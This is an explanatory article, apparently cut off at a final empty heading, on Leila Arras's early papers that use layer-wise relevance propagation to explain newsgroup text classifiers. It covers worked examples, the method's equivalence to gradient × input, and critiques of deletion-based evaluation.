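# Leila Arras's early work on explaining text classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation

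## What did the two papers set out to explain, and with which classifiers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning classifier. It passes the classifier's output score backward through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Researchers based mostly in Berlin introduced it in 2015 for images, where the inputs are pixels. In 2016 and 2017, Leila Arras, of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, and four co-authors published two papers that applied the method to text, where the inputs stand for words.

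A text classifier assigns a document to one category from a fixed list. The classifiers in the two papers sort posts from internet discussion groups by topic, such as spaceflight, medicine or motorcycles. They compute a score for each topic and pick the highest, but the scores don't show which words made the difference. Arras and her co-authors wanted to give each word a number, called its relevance, that is positive if the word supports the class, negative if it opposes the class and close to zero if it hardly matters. The target class is the class whose score one wants to explain, and it can differ from the class the classifier picked. For example, one can ask which words in a post about spaceflight count toward medicine.

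A classifier can be accurate for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using part of the same collection that Arras used. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly, but their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

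### The authors and their starting point

Arras holds a master's degree in computer science from Technische Universität (TU) Berlin and is now a doctoral researcher at the Heinrich Hertz Institute, according to *Leila Arras*, her profile page at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute for AI. Her co-authors on both papers were Franziska Horn and Grégoire Montavon of TU Berlin, Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin and Korea University, and Wojciech Samek of the Heinrich Hertz Institute. According to a preprint of the second paper, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, all five designed the experiments and wrote the text, everyone except Horn worked on the theory, and Arras alone performed the experiments.

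*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) had introduced the method a year earlier, to split the output of image classifiers into contributions from single pixels. Montavon, Müller and Samek, who were among its six authors, also worked on the text papers. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints, chiefly that the contributions in every layer must add up to the output score. They did not tie it to one algorithm, so anyone who applies it to a new kind of network has to choose rules for that network's layers. They covered both neural networks and support vector machines, and Arras would later compare one of each.

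Most explanations of text classifiers at the time used gradients, the derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to its inputs. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) scored each sentence of a film review. They multiplied the derivative of the training loss by the vector that represents the sentence, summed the products and took the absolute value. They then gave only the top-scoring sentences to a separate, simpler classifier. It labelled 82.84% of reviews correctly from the top fifth of the sentences, compared with 83.04% from the full reviews and 73.20% from a random fifth.

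Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, scored the individual numbers in each word's vector by the size of the derivative and judged the results by looking at coloured heatmaps. They found that one of their networks correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the scores wrongly put all the emphasis on the second clause. They concluded that a first derivative only roughly approximates what a word contributes. Both gradient methods also discard the sign, so a word that counts against a class can score as high as a word that counts for it.

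LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes random sets of words from a document, records how the classifier's output changes and fits a small linear model to the results. It works with any classifier and its weights can be positive or negative, but each explanation takes many runs of the classifier (5,000 samples in one of the LIME paper's timing examples). Arras and her co-authors cite this amount of computation as a drawback of sampling methods. Neither of their two papers includes LIME in its experiments, so they compare LRP only with gradients.

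The first paper, *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, by Arras, Horn and colleagues, appeared at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Berlin in August 2016. It was the first to apply LRP to natural language. It explains the predictions of one neural network and compares LRP with sensitivity analysis, a gradient-based baseline, by deleting words and measuring the change in accuracy. It also sums each document's word vectors, weighted by relevance, into a single vector and plots these document vectors.

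Arras, Horn and colleagues published the second paper, *What is relevant in a text document?*, in the journal *PLOS ONE* on 11 August 2017. They added two more networks and an older type of classifier that works on word counts. They also used the document vectors to compute a measure, the explanatory power index, meant to rank classifiers by how explainable they are.

### The newsgroup posts

Both papers use 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from Usenet, a discussion system that predates web forums. The posts come from twenty groups, including sci.space, sci.med, rec.motorcycles and talk.politics.guns. Some groups cover similar topics, such as the one on IBM-compatible hardware and the one on Macintosh hardware, or the three on religion or atheism. Arras and her co-authors used the version that splits the posts by date, with 11,314 earlier posts for training and 7,532 later ones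 for testing.

To prepare each post, the authors removed the header by splitting the text at the first blank line, then broke the rest into tokens (roughly, words). They kept only tokens made up of letters, hyphens, dots and apostrophes, with at least one letter, which removed numbers and punctuation. They cut each post off after 400 tokens to simplify training the networks.

Signature files and passages quoted from other posts can give away a post's group, as headers can. The posts contain both, according to the description in the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999), and neither paper mentions removing them. Arras and colleagues write in the 2017 paper that they applied no further preprocessing, apart from lowercasing for the word-count classifier, so signatures and quotations stayed in unless they fell beyond the 400-token limit.

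This matters because signatures and quotations can both contain the names of regular posters. scikit-learn's *Real world datasets*, from the software library's guide, recommends stripping headers, signatures and quotations. In its example, with four of the groups and a simple classifier, stripping all three from the test posts lowers the F-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 0.88 to 0.77. Part of that drop must come from the headers, which Arras and her co-authors did remove, so the figure does not apply to their experiments. Names did remain in their data, though. An older edition of the guide, scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, lists "henry" among the ten strongest features for sci.space. In the 2017 paper, the same name ranks thirteenth among the words most relevant to sci.space for the word-count classifier, and 79.1% of its 201 occurrences in the training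 posts are in that group.

### The convolutional network

The main classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along its input. It has few parts and follows the design in Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014).

The network's input is a word vector of 300 numbers for each token, so a post of 400 tokens becomes a grid of 300 by 400 numbers. Arras and her co-authors took these vectors ready-made from word2vec, a model that learns them from unlabelled text by predicting a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. They kept the vectors fixed during training and used a vector of zeros for any word missing from word2vec.

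Next come the filters. In the network of the 2016 paper each filter covers two consecutive words, so it has 600 weights and one added constant, the bias. Write v(t) for the 600 numbers that represent the words at positions t and t + 1, w for the filter's weights and b for its bias. The filter's response at position t is then

r(t) = max(0, w · v(t) + b)

where the dot means that one multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. The maximum with zero turns every negative result into zero. This step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it is one of the two places where the network departs from a plain weighted sum.

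The other is the pooling step, which keeps only each filter's largest response. A post of 400 tokens has 399 pairs of neighbouring words, and each filter produces a response for every pair. If a filter responds with 0.2 to one pair, 3.1 to another and 0 to the rest, the network passes on only the 3.1, wherever that pair appears in the post. With 800 filters, this reduces a post of any length to 800 numbers. A pair that does not produce the largest response for any filter contributes nothing to the final scores, so most of the text can drop out at this step.

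A linear layer turns the 800 numbers into twenty scores, one per topic. If m(j) is the largest response of filter j, the score for class c is

s(c) = Σ m(j) · u(j, c) + b(c)

with a weight u(j, c) for every combination of filter and class, a bias b(c) for every class, and a sum that runs over all 800 filters. A standard formula, the softmax, can convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. LRP starts from the scores before that conversion.

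For the 2017 paper, the authors trained three such networks, named CNN1, CNN2 and CNN3 after the number of consecutive words that a filter covers. Word order does not affect CNN1's output. Because CNN1 keeps only the maximum, its output is also the same whether a word occurs once or ten times.

### The word-count classifier

The second type of classifier is a much older idea. It ignores word order and represents a post as a bag of words, a list with one entry for every word in the training vocabulary. Here the list has 70,631 entries, most of them zero for any given post.

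The entries are TFIDF weights, which rise with a word's count in the post and fall with the number of posts that contain it. Arras and her co-authors used

count × (1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + n)))

where N is the number of training posts and n the number of those that contain the word. A word found in every post gets the factor 1. With natural logarithms, a word found in only nine of the 11,314 posts gets a factor of about 8, so a single occurrence weighs as much as eight occurrences of the common word. Because the factor never falls below 1, words like "the" keep some weight, and the authors give this as part of the reason why they turn up in the explanations of this classifier. After the weighting, the authors scaled each post's list to length one, so that long posts do not get larger values merely for being long.

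On these lists they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two sets of examples. It learns one boundary per topic, separating that topic from the other nineteen. The score for class c is a single weighted sum,

s(c) = w(c) · x + b(c)

where x is the post's list of TFIDF weights and w(c) and b(c) are the weights and bias for the class. The 2017 paper calls the combination BoW/SVM.

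In the bag of words, each word has its own entry, unrelated to the others, and a word that never occurred in training has none. For example, "weightlessness" appears in a sci.space test post but not in the training posts, so it has no effect on the BoW/SVM's scores. The CNN can respond to it because word2vec provides a vector for it, near the vectors of related words. The two classifiers also treat repetition differently. In the BoW/SVM, each further occurrence of a word raises its weight relative to the rest of the post.

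### Four classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

On the 7,532 test posts the four classifiers performed as follows.

| Classifier | Consecutive words per filter | Number of filters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoW/SVM | none | none | 80.10% |
| CNN1 | 1 | 600 | 79.79% |
| CNN2 | 2 | 800 | 80.19% |
| CNN3 | 3 | 600 | 79.75% |

CNN2 matches the 2016 paper's network in its filters and accuracy. It classifies about seven more test posts correctly than the BoW/SVM. The accuracies of the four classifiers differ by at most 0.44 percentage points, which is no larger than the expected sampling error for a single accuracy on a test set of this size, so we can't rank them from the table.

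The figures are respectable but not the best of their time. In the 2016 paper, Arras and colleagues put the highest published accuracy on this collection at 83.0%. They tuned the SVM by ten-fold cross-validation, but stopped tuning the networks once the performance seemed reasonable for their purpose. They explain the tie by saying that topics differ so much in vocabulary that a linear boundary in a space of 70,000 words already separates most of them. They also point to earlier work in which convolutional networks outperformed linear TFIDF classifiers only on collections of millions of documents.

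The tie in accuracy is useful for comparing explanations. If the CNN had been far more accurate, more sensible words in its explanations might only have reflected better predictions. With equal accuracy, a difference in the words must have another cause, though the two classifiers can still make errors on different posts. The accuracies in the table also don't help someone choose between the classifiers, so the words each one depends on become a reason to prefer one. Ribeiro and colleagues give a case where this reason should outweigh accuracy. Of their two classifiers for Christianity and atheism, the one with the higher validation accuracy had worse grounds for its decisions.

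When an explanation of the BoW/SVM ranks "henry" near the top for sci.space, the explanation may correctly reveal a flaw in the classifier. Judging an explanation method therefore requires holding the classifier fixed and varying the method, as the deletion tests do with LRP and sensitivity analysis. The 2017 paper's claim that the CNN is more explainable than the BoW/SVM instead requires applying one method to both classifiers.

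## How does layer-wise relevance propagation score each word?

LRP works on a trained classifier without changing it. After the network scores a post, LRP divides the target class's score among the units in the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until every number in every word vector has a share.

A reader can follow the steps by hand with a tiny network. Suppose a post consists of the words "orbit", "ride" and "the", and each word vector has two numbers instead of 300: (2, 0.5) for "orbit", (0, 1) for "ride" and (0.5, 0.25) for "the". The network has two filters, each covering one word at a time. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first filter responds to a word's first number and the second filter to its second. The class "space" has a weight of +3 for the first filter and −2 for the second, and the network has no biases.

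"Orbit" produces the first filter's largest response, 2, and "ride" produces the second filter's, 1. The score for "space" is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4.

### From the class score back to the words

Arras and colleagues start from the target class's score before the softmax and set the relevance of all other classes to zero. In the example, the starting relevance is 4.

With this choice, the method explains each class's score in isolation. If a word adds the same amount to all twenty scores, it gets positive relevance for every class, although it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, noticed this problem in a related method of their own and proposed subtracting from each weight its average over the classes. The two text papers don't make this correction, so a positive relevance in them means that a word raised the target class's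 score, but the word may have raised other classes' scores as much or more.

The first backward step goes from the class score to the filters. In the forward pass, filter j added m(j) · u(j, c) to the score, its largest response times its weight for the class. The rule divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions, after splitting the class's bias b(c) and a small constant ε equally among the F filters:

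z(j) = m(j) · u(j, c) + (b(c) ± ε) / F

R(j) = s(c) · z(j) / Σ z(j′)

The sum runs over all filters, and ε takes the sign of the score. ε, which both papers set to 0.01, keeps the denominator away from zero. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.99 add up to 0.01, and dividing by that would turn a relevance of 1 into shares of 1,000 and −999. A very large ε would make all shares equal, so ε has to stay small.

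In the example, the contributions are 6 and −2, which add up to 4, so without ε the filters receive exactly 6 and −2. With ε at 0.01, they receive about 5.99 and −1.99. The rest of the example leaves ε out.

The next step reverses the pooling. All of a filter's relevance goes to the position in the post that produced its largest response. "Orbit" receives the 6 and "ride" the −2, while "the" receives nothing because it produced neither filter's largest response. Under this winner-take-all rule, a fourth word that gave the first filter a response of 1.9 would get no relevance from that filter, even though the score would fall only to 3.7 if that word replaced "orbit" as the winner.

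The proportional rule applies again at the convolution, where it divides each filter's relevance among the numbers in the winning word vectors. Each number's contribution is its value times the filter's weight for it, and the rule splits the filter's bias and ε equally among all the numbers the filter covers. For "orbit", the contributions to the first filter are 2 × 1 and 0.5 × 0, so the first number receives the whole 6. For "ride", the second number receives the −2.

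The 2016 paper uses filters two words wide, so this step also divides relevance between neighbouring words. Suppose a filter has a relevance of 6, and the first word of a pair contributes 4 to its response while the second contributes −1, for a total of 3. The words then get relevances of 8 and −2. The second word counts as evidence against the class because it weakened a response that supported the class.

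Finally, Arras and colleagues add up the relevance of all 300 numbers in a word's vector. This gives one score for each position in the post, so the same word can have different scores in two places. In the example, "orbit" gets +6, "ride" −2 and "the" 0.

### Conservation and the choice of rule

The three word scores add up to 4, the score for "space". Bach and colleagues require this property, called conservation, of every layer. It lets a reader interpret a word's relevance as an amount of the score.

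The rule in the two text papers conserves relevance exactly because it distributes every part of the denominator, including the bias and ε, among the inputs. One of Bach and colleagues' original rules also includes the bias and ε in the denominator but doesn't distribute them, so some relevance is lost. In the example with ε at 0.01, that rule would give the filters 5.985 and −1.995, which add up to 3.99.

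However, conservation does not guarantee a sensible explanation. As a counterexample, Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For contributions of 6 and −2, the rule gives scores of 3 and 1. The total is still 4, but "ride" now appears to support "space". They rejected the rule as unrealistic for many classification problems because it gives all inputs the same sign.

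Other rules give relevance scores the same signs but different sizes, so the size of a score depends on the rule as well as on the classifier. For images, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately and, with their settings, doubles the positive side. At the linear layer of the example, it would give +8 and −4. They write that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. The discussion of gradients below applies to the proportional rule that Arras used.

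### The version for word counts

The BoW/SVM has a single layer, so LRP needs only one step. For a word i that occurs in the post, Arras and colleagues compute

R(i) = w(i) · x(i) + b / D

where w(i) is the word's weight for the target class, x(i) its TFIDF value, b the bias for the class and D the number of non-zero entries in the post's list. D is thus the number of different words in the post that the classifier knows.

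Bach and colleagues divide the bias by the total number of inputs in their formula for a linear classifier. With 70,631 inputs here, nearly all of the bias would go to words that the post does not contain. Dividing by D keeps the bias within the post, but each word's share then depends on how many different words the post has. A bias of −0.5 lowers each word's relevance by 0.05 in a post with ten different words and by 0.002 in a post with 250. The words in a post keep the same relevance ranking, but in a short post a word that weakly supports the class can end up with negative relevance.

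Each word has one score per post, wherever it stands.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis (SA), the baseline in both papers, scores an input by the squared derivative of the class score:

R(i) = (∂s(c) / ∂x(i))²

Sensitivity analysis (SA) scores a word by squaring the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to each number in the word's vector, then adding the squares. In the example, raising the first number of "orbit" slightly raises the classifier's score by three times that amount. Changing its second number slightly has no effect, because "ride" holds the maximum of the second filter. The derivatives for "orbit" are therefore (3, 0), and its SA score is 9. The derivatives for "ride" are (0, −2), which gives a score of 4. Both derivatives for "the" are zero, so its score is 0.

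The SA scores of 9, 4 and 0 rank the words in the same order as the absolute LRP scores, but without the minus sign of "ride", SA cannot show that the word counts against the class. The SA scores add up to 13, the squared length of the gradient, so SA divides up a measure of how steeply the score changes rather than the score itself, as LRP does.

The example is based on a case in the 2016 paper. Arras and colleagues found that LRP gave the word "ride" in a sci.space post strongly negative relevance when the target class was not rec.motorcycles. Sensitivity analysis (SA) highlighted the same word, though not heavily, as if it were relevant to those classes.

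SA also leaves out the input's own value. For the BoW/SVM it reduces to w(i)², so a word's score is the same in every post, and even a word that does not occur in the post can score high. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two investments, of $100,000 and $1,000. Each dollar in the first grows to $1.05 and each dollar in the second to $10. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, help someone decide where to put the next dollar, but the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

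SA shows where changes to the input would affect the score. That is a legitimate thing to ask, but it doesn't tell a reader which words led to a decision. On a photograph of a scooter, for example, Samek and colleagues found that SA marked parts of the empty street, and they note that adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score.

LRP and SA often give the same word the highest score, but their top four words rarely match. Arras and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,165 test posts about space, medicine and computer graphics, using the CNN with two-word filters. The top word was the same in 81.9% of the posts, the top two in 42.6% and the top four in 4.0%.

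### The same scores from an ordinary gradient

A different gradient score, gradient × input, multiplies each input by its derivative, without squaring. In May 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that LRP with the proportional rule reduces to gradient × input as ε goes to zero, in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

The proof for Arras's kind of network is short if there are no biases. At the linear layer the contributions add up to s(c), which is also the relevance to divide, so the two cancel and filter j gets m(j) · u(j, c). Pooling hands this amount to the winning position. There, an input number v(i) contributed v(i) · w(i, j) to the response m(j), where w(i, j) is its weight in the filter. Its share is

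[v(i) · w(i, j) / m(j)] · m(j) · u(j, c) = v(i) · w(i, j) · u(j, c)

and m(j) cancels as well. The same number can take part in the winning responses of several filters, so one adds up its shares:

R(i) = v(i) · Σ w(i, j) · u(j, c)

The sum runs over the filters whose largest response came from a stretch of text containing v(i), and it equals the derivative of the class score with respect to v(i). A small change in v(i) alters the largest response of only those filters, each at the rate w(i, j), and the linear layer multiplies each change by u(j, c). A filter that responds to nothing in the post adds zero to both the sum and the derivative.

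In the example, gradient × input gives 3 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 6 for "orbit" and 0 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 for "ride".

| Word | Word vector | Derivatives | LRP | Gradient × input | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orbit | (2, 0.5) | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| ride | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| the | (0.5, 0.25) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 4 | 13 |

The result also holds for deeper networks, because the denominators of neighbouring layers cancel in the same way. Kindermans, Müller (a co-author of both text papers) and colleagues proved this layer by layer in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* in November 2016. They point out that for any single input, such a network computes a weighted sum whose terms are the LRP scores. They also warn that multiplying by the input assumes that every part of the input is informative. When they added noise to images of handwritten digits,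 the LRP heatmaps became worse, while those from the gradient alone stayed fairly stable.

Ancona and colleagues explain when the equivalence fails. LRP always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a neuron's output to its input replaces the slope of its activation function. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the slope are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For the hyperbolic tangent, another common activation function, the ratio at an input of 2 is about 0.48, while the slope is about 0.07. Recurrent networks and transformers, which Arras studied later, contain other operations that also make the two methods' scores differ.

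LRP and gradient × input scores can stay close when ε is not zero. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast a simple chaotic system. With ε at 0.1, ten times Arras's value, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. When they switched one layer to a rule that passes on only positive contributions, the correlation fell to 0.68.

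Because of this equivalence, a relevance score only estimates how the output would change if an input became zero. Gradient × input makes this estimate by assuming that the slope stays constant. In the example, setting the vector of "orbit" to zero lowers the score by 4.5 instead of the estimated 6, because "the" takes over the first filter. Removing "ride" raises the score by 1 instead of the estimated 2. Ancona and colleagues proved that neither LRP nor gradient × input can match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the model behaves linearly.

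### What biases change

The rule in the two text papers is no longer exactly equivalent to gradient × input when the network has biases. If the class "space" has a bias of 1, the score rises to 5. Arras's rule gives each of the two filters half of the bias, so "orbit" gets 6.5 and "ride" gets −1.5. Gradient × input still gives 6 and −2, which add up to 4, because the bias doesn't change the derivatives. With a bias of 5, the relevance of "ride" would become positive (+0.5), although the word's effect on the score is the same. The filters' biases cause a similar difference, because with two-word filters the rule gives each word of a winning pair half of the filter's bias.

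Bach's rule, which leaves the bias's share with the bias, matches gradient × input as ε goes to zero but loses part of the total. The rule in the text papers keeps the total, but its scores differ from gradient × input. The papers do not report the size of the biases in the trained networks, so we can't say how much the two sets of scores would have differed on the newsgroup posts.

Arras soon stopped sharing out the biases by default. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) made this optional and left it off unless stated otherwise. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) treats the bias as an extra neuron that keeps its own share of the relevance. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) state that the scores add up to the model's output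 only if all biases are zero. They also give their own proof that gradient × input implements the proportional rule at ε = 0, and prefer to compute the scores this way because it involves no division and so needs no stabiliser.

### The missing baseline

Neither text paper tests gradient × input or cites the derivations by Shrikumar or Kindermans and their colleagues. Shrikumar's derivation appeared about three months before the workshop paper and more than a year before the journal article. Three of Arras's co-authors, Samek, Montavon and Müller, cited the Shrikumar paper in their 2016 overview of LRP, though only in a list of explanation methods.

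Gradient × input would have been an easy baseline to add. It takes one ordinary backward pass, which neural-network libraries provide, whereas the LRP code that Arras and colleagues pointed to in 2016 was for images. It would also have been much harder to beat than SA because, like LRP, it keeps the sign and uses the word's own vector, while SA does neither. When LRP does better than SA, in the deletion test or elsewhere, those two differences may be the whole reason, rather than the layer-by-layer propagation.

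## Does deleting high-scoring words show that the scores are right?

Arras and her co-authors had no record of which words their network depended on, so they tested the relevance scores indirectly, by deleting words. If a word matters to a classifier, removing it should change the classifier's output, and removing the highest-scoring words should change it most. Arras and her colleagues took the idea from image experiments in which some of the same researchers had altered the most relevant parts of a picture first.

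### The deletion experiments

Arras and her colleagues deleted up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 tokens after preprocessing. They deleted a word by replacing its vector with zeros. They computed the relevance scores once, on the complete post, and did not update them as they deleted words. After each deletion, they had the network classify the posts again and recorded its accuracy.

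They did the same with SA scores and with randomly chosen words, averaging the random results over ten runs. Some random deletions have no effect, because words missing from word2vec already have a vector of zeros. They therefore also ran a random version that skipped such words, and it gave almost the same results.

The 2017 paper contains three experiments, each on CNN1, CNN2 and CNN3. The 2016 paper contains only the experiments in the first two rows of this table, on its single network.

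| Posts at the start | Class explained | Words deleted first | Sign of a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Highest relevance | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Misclassified | True class | Lowest relevance | Accuracy rises quickly |
| Misclassified | Predicted class | Highest relevance | Accuracy rises quickly |

Samek, Wiegand and Müller's overview of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), plots the fall in accuracy for 4,154 newsgroup posts. These are presumably the correctly classified ones, which would leave about 800 for the two experiments on misclassified posts.

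Accuracy starts at 100% on the correctly classified posts and at zero on the others, so it can only fall in the first group and only rise in the second, and almost any damage to the text will change it. The comparison with random deletion is therefore essential. In all three experiments, deleting words by LRP score changed the accuracy more than deleting them by SA score or at random. The paper shows these results as curves and does not list the accuracies.

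On correctly classified posts, SA did clearly better than random deletion. SA did worse when Arras and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring words from misclassified posts. They attribute this partly to SA scores having no sign. The lowest possible SA score is zero, so deletion by SA starts with words that have no influence, while deletion by LRP starts with words that count against the true class.

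The three-word example shows that signed scores can be enough to give LRP an advantage over SA. LRP ranks the words "orbit" (+6), "the" (0) and "ride" (−2), while SA ranks them "orbit" (9), "ride" (4) and "the" (0). Both rankings put "orbit" first, and deleting it lowers the score for "space" from 4 to −0.5. The next word deleted under LRP is "the", which lowers the score to −2. Under SA it is "ride", and the score rises to 1 because "ride" counted against the class. Gradient × input ranks the words in the same order as LRP, so it would have done as well as LRP.

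The real posts show a similar pattern. With CNN2, LRP and SA usually agreed on a post's top word but rarely on its top four. The first deletion therefore usually removes the same word, and most of the gap between the two curves must come from later deletions. With the BoW/SVM, the methods agreed on the top word in only 50.9% of the posts and on the top four in 1.6%.

Arras and her colleagues left the BoW/SVM out of the deletion experiments because removing a word from its list of counts is a different operation from setting a word's vector to zero in a CNN. They compared the three CNNs on correctly classified posts. The accuracy of CNN2 and CNN3 fell faster than that of CNN1, whether LRP or SA chose the words. They suggest that with wider filters, deleting a word also obscures the meaning of the surrounding words, and they treat the faster drop as weak evidence that the filters respond to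 phrases.

Repeated words may also affect the results. If a word appears twice, deleting one copy doesn't change CNN1's output, even when the word has high relevance. In CNN2, the second copy usually has different neighbours, so it only partly replaces the first.

### An assumption that LRP and the test share

Apart from the biases, LRP matches gradient × input in these networks, so its scores estimate the effect of setting an input to zero. The deletion experiments set word vectors to zero, so they measure something close to what LRP estimates, while SA estimates the effect of small changes. This overlap gives LRP an advantage over SA from the start, and neither paper discusses it.

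The test is not circular, because the estimate can be wrong, as it was for "orbit" in the example. Such errors could have added up over 50 deletions and spoiled the ranking, but LRP still did best. The experiments show that LRP ranks words well by the effect of setting them to zero, but not whether that effect is the right standard for an explanation.

Arras later pointed out a similar overlap for occlusion, which scores a word by removing it and recording how the output changes. When Arras, Osman and colleagues included occlusion in a deletion test in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), they noted that it computes its scores in much the same way as the test itself.

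*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that give each input a score, describes a measure called infidelity. It is the average squared difference, over many alterations of the input, between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. For a fixed set of alterations, a least-squares formula gives the scores with the lowest infidelity. A method can therefore do well because it suits the chosen alterations, and different alterations can favour different methods, which is a reason for caution about deletion tests too.

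One remedy is to replace inputs with something other than zero. For images, Samek and colleagues overwrote small patches with random values to avoid bias, and LRP still outperformed SA on 5,040 pictures. For the newsgroup posts, they used zeros. Replacing each word with a random one instead would have tested the text results in the same way.

### Text with holes in it

Deleting the 50 most relevant words from a post leaves text unlike a normal post. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that a classifier's output on such unfamiliar input depends partly on accidents, such as the random weights it started training with. Accuracy may therefore fall because the text is damaged as well as because evidence has been removed.

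*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts masking words as a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. This objection has less force for Arras's newsgroup networks than for many others, because they were trained on something similar. Every word missing from word2vec was entered as a vector of zeros. A few more zero vectors would still resemble the training data, but 50 of them make up half of the shortest posts, and they replace the most informative words.

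Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, object that deleting a word also changes the contribution of other words in the same phrase. In CNN2, for example, each word belongs to two pairs, and deleting it alters both. They instead set whole columns of the word vectors to zero, which removed the same few numbers from every word in a review.

The results were mixed. On positive reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses, removing the 150 columns with the highest LRP scores reduced accuracy to 2.1%, compared with 92.7% for random columns. On negative reviews, accuracy stayed at 95.65% with LRP but fell to 92.35% with random columns, so LRP did worse than random selection.

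Recent studies of large language models show that how words are removed can reverse the result of this test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removed the rest, the opposite of Arras's procedure. They counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random tokens did. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, tokens chosen by one Llama 3.2 model's attention weights beat random ones 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% of the time, worse than chance, when they replaced the other tokens with words from unrelated examples.

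When words were deleted, the explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Basu and Chakraborty therefore insist on a random baseline, which both of Arras's papers include but many later tests lack. But Arras's papers use only one way of removing words, so they can't show whether the ranking of LRP over sensitivity analysis depends on how words are removed.

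Some researchers avoid complete deletion by masking each word with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher average scores can then keep more words and do better for that reason alone. Arras's design avoids this problem because every method deletes the same number of words.

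Removal tests can also miss faults. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that, in models that had failed to learn their task, plain gradients had the strongest bias toward particular words and positions. Gradients scored .00 on two standard removal measures, but so did other methods, so the measures did not reveal the bias.

### Spliced newsgroup posts

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested LRP on the same newsgroup collection without deleting any words. They split the test posts into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time, so one text might contain sentences about medicine, motorcycles and space. A classifier then assigned each text to a topic. If it chose space, the word with the highest relevance for space should come from a post in the space group.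 They discarded the 14% to 20% of texts in which no sentence came from the chosen group.

Their CNN resembled Arras's, with filters five words wide. The word LRP scored highest came from the right group in 89% of the texts, compared with 21% for a randomly chosen word. This result, from an independent team using whole sentences, supports Arras's conclusion. The length of the gradient, which ranks words exactly as SA does, reached 79%, so LRP again did better than SA.

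Gradient × input, the baseline missing from Arras's two papers, also scored 89%. Poerner and colleagues conclude that gradient × input and LRP are practically equivalent on this kind of network, as expected from the mathematics. Any method that keeps the sign and uses the word's own vector would therefore have the same lead over SA.

The spliced texts also have a weakness, because a sentence from a medical post can contain good evidence for another topic. The authors warn against taking the absolute percentages too literally but consider the comparison between methods sound. They also tested the methods on 188 posts in which a person had marked the relevant words, excluding those that the classifier got wrong. On the CNN, LRP and gradient × input both gave the highest score to a marked word in 79% of cases, compared with 74% for the gradient's length and 8% for random choice.

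Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in the electronics group. LRP marked it as relevant to electronics and the human annotator did not, but a classifier has probably learned to use it. An explanation that left out the name would therefore be less accurate, even if it looked more sensible.

The spliced-post test examines only the highest-scoring word, so it can't check negative relevance. The main evidence from newsgroup posts that LRP finds words that count against a class is still the deletion experiment on misclassified posts.

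### Recurrent networks

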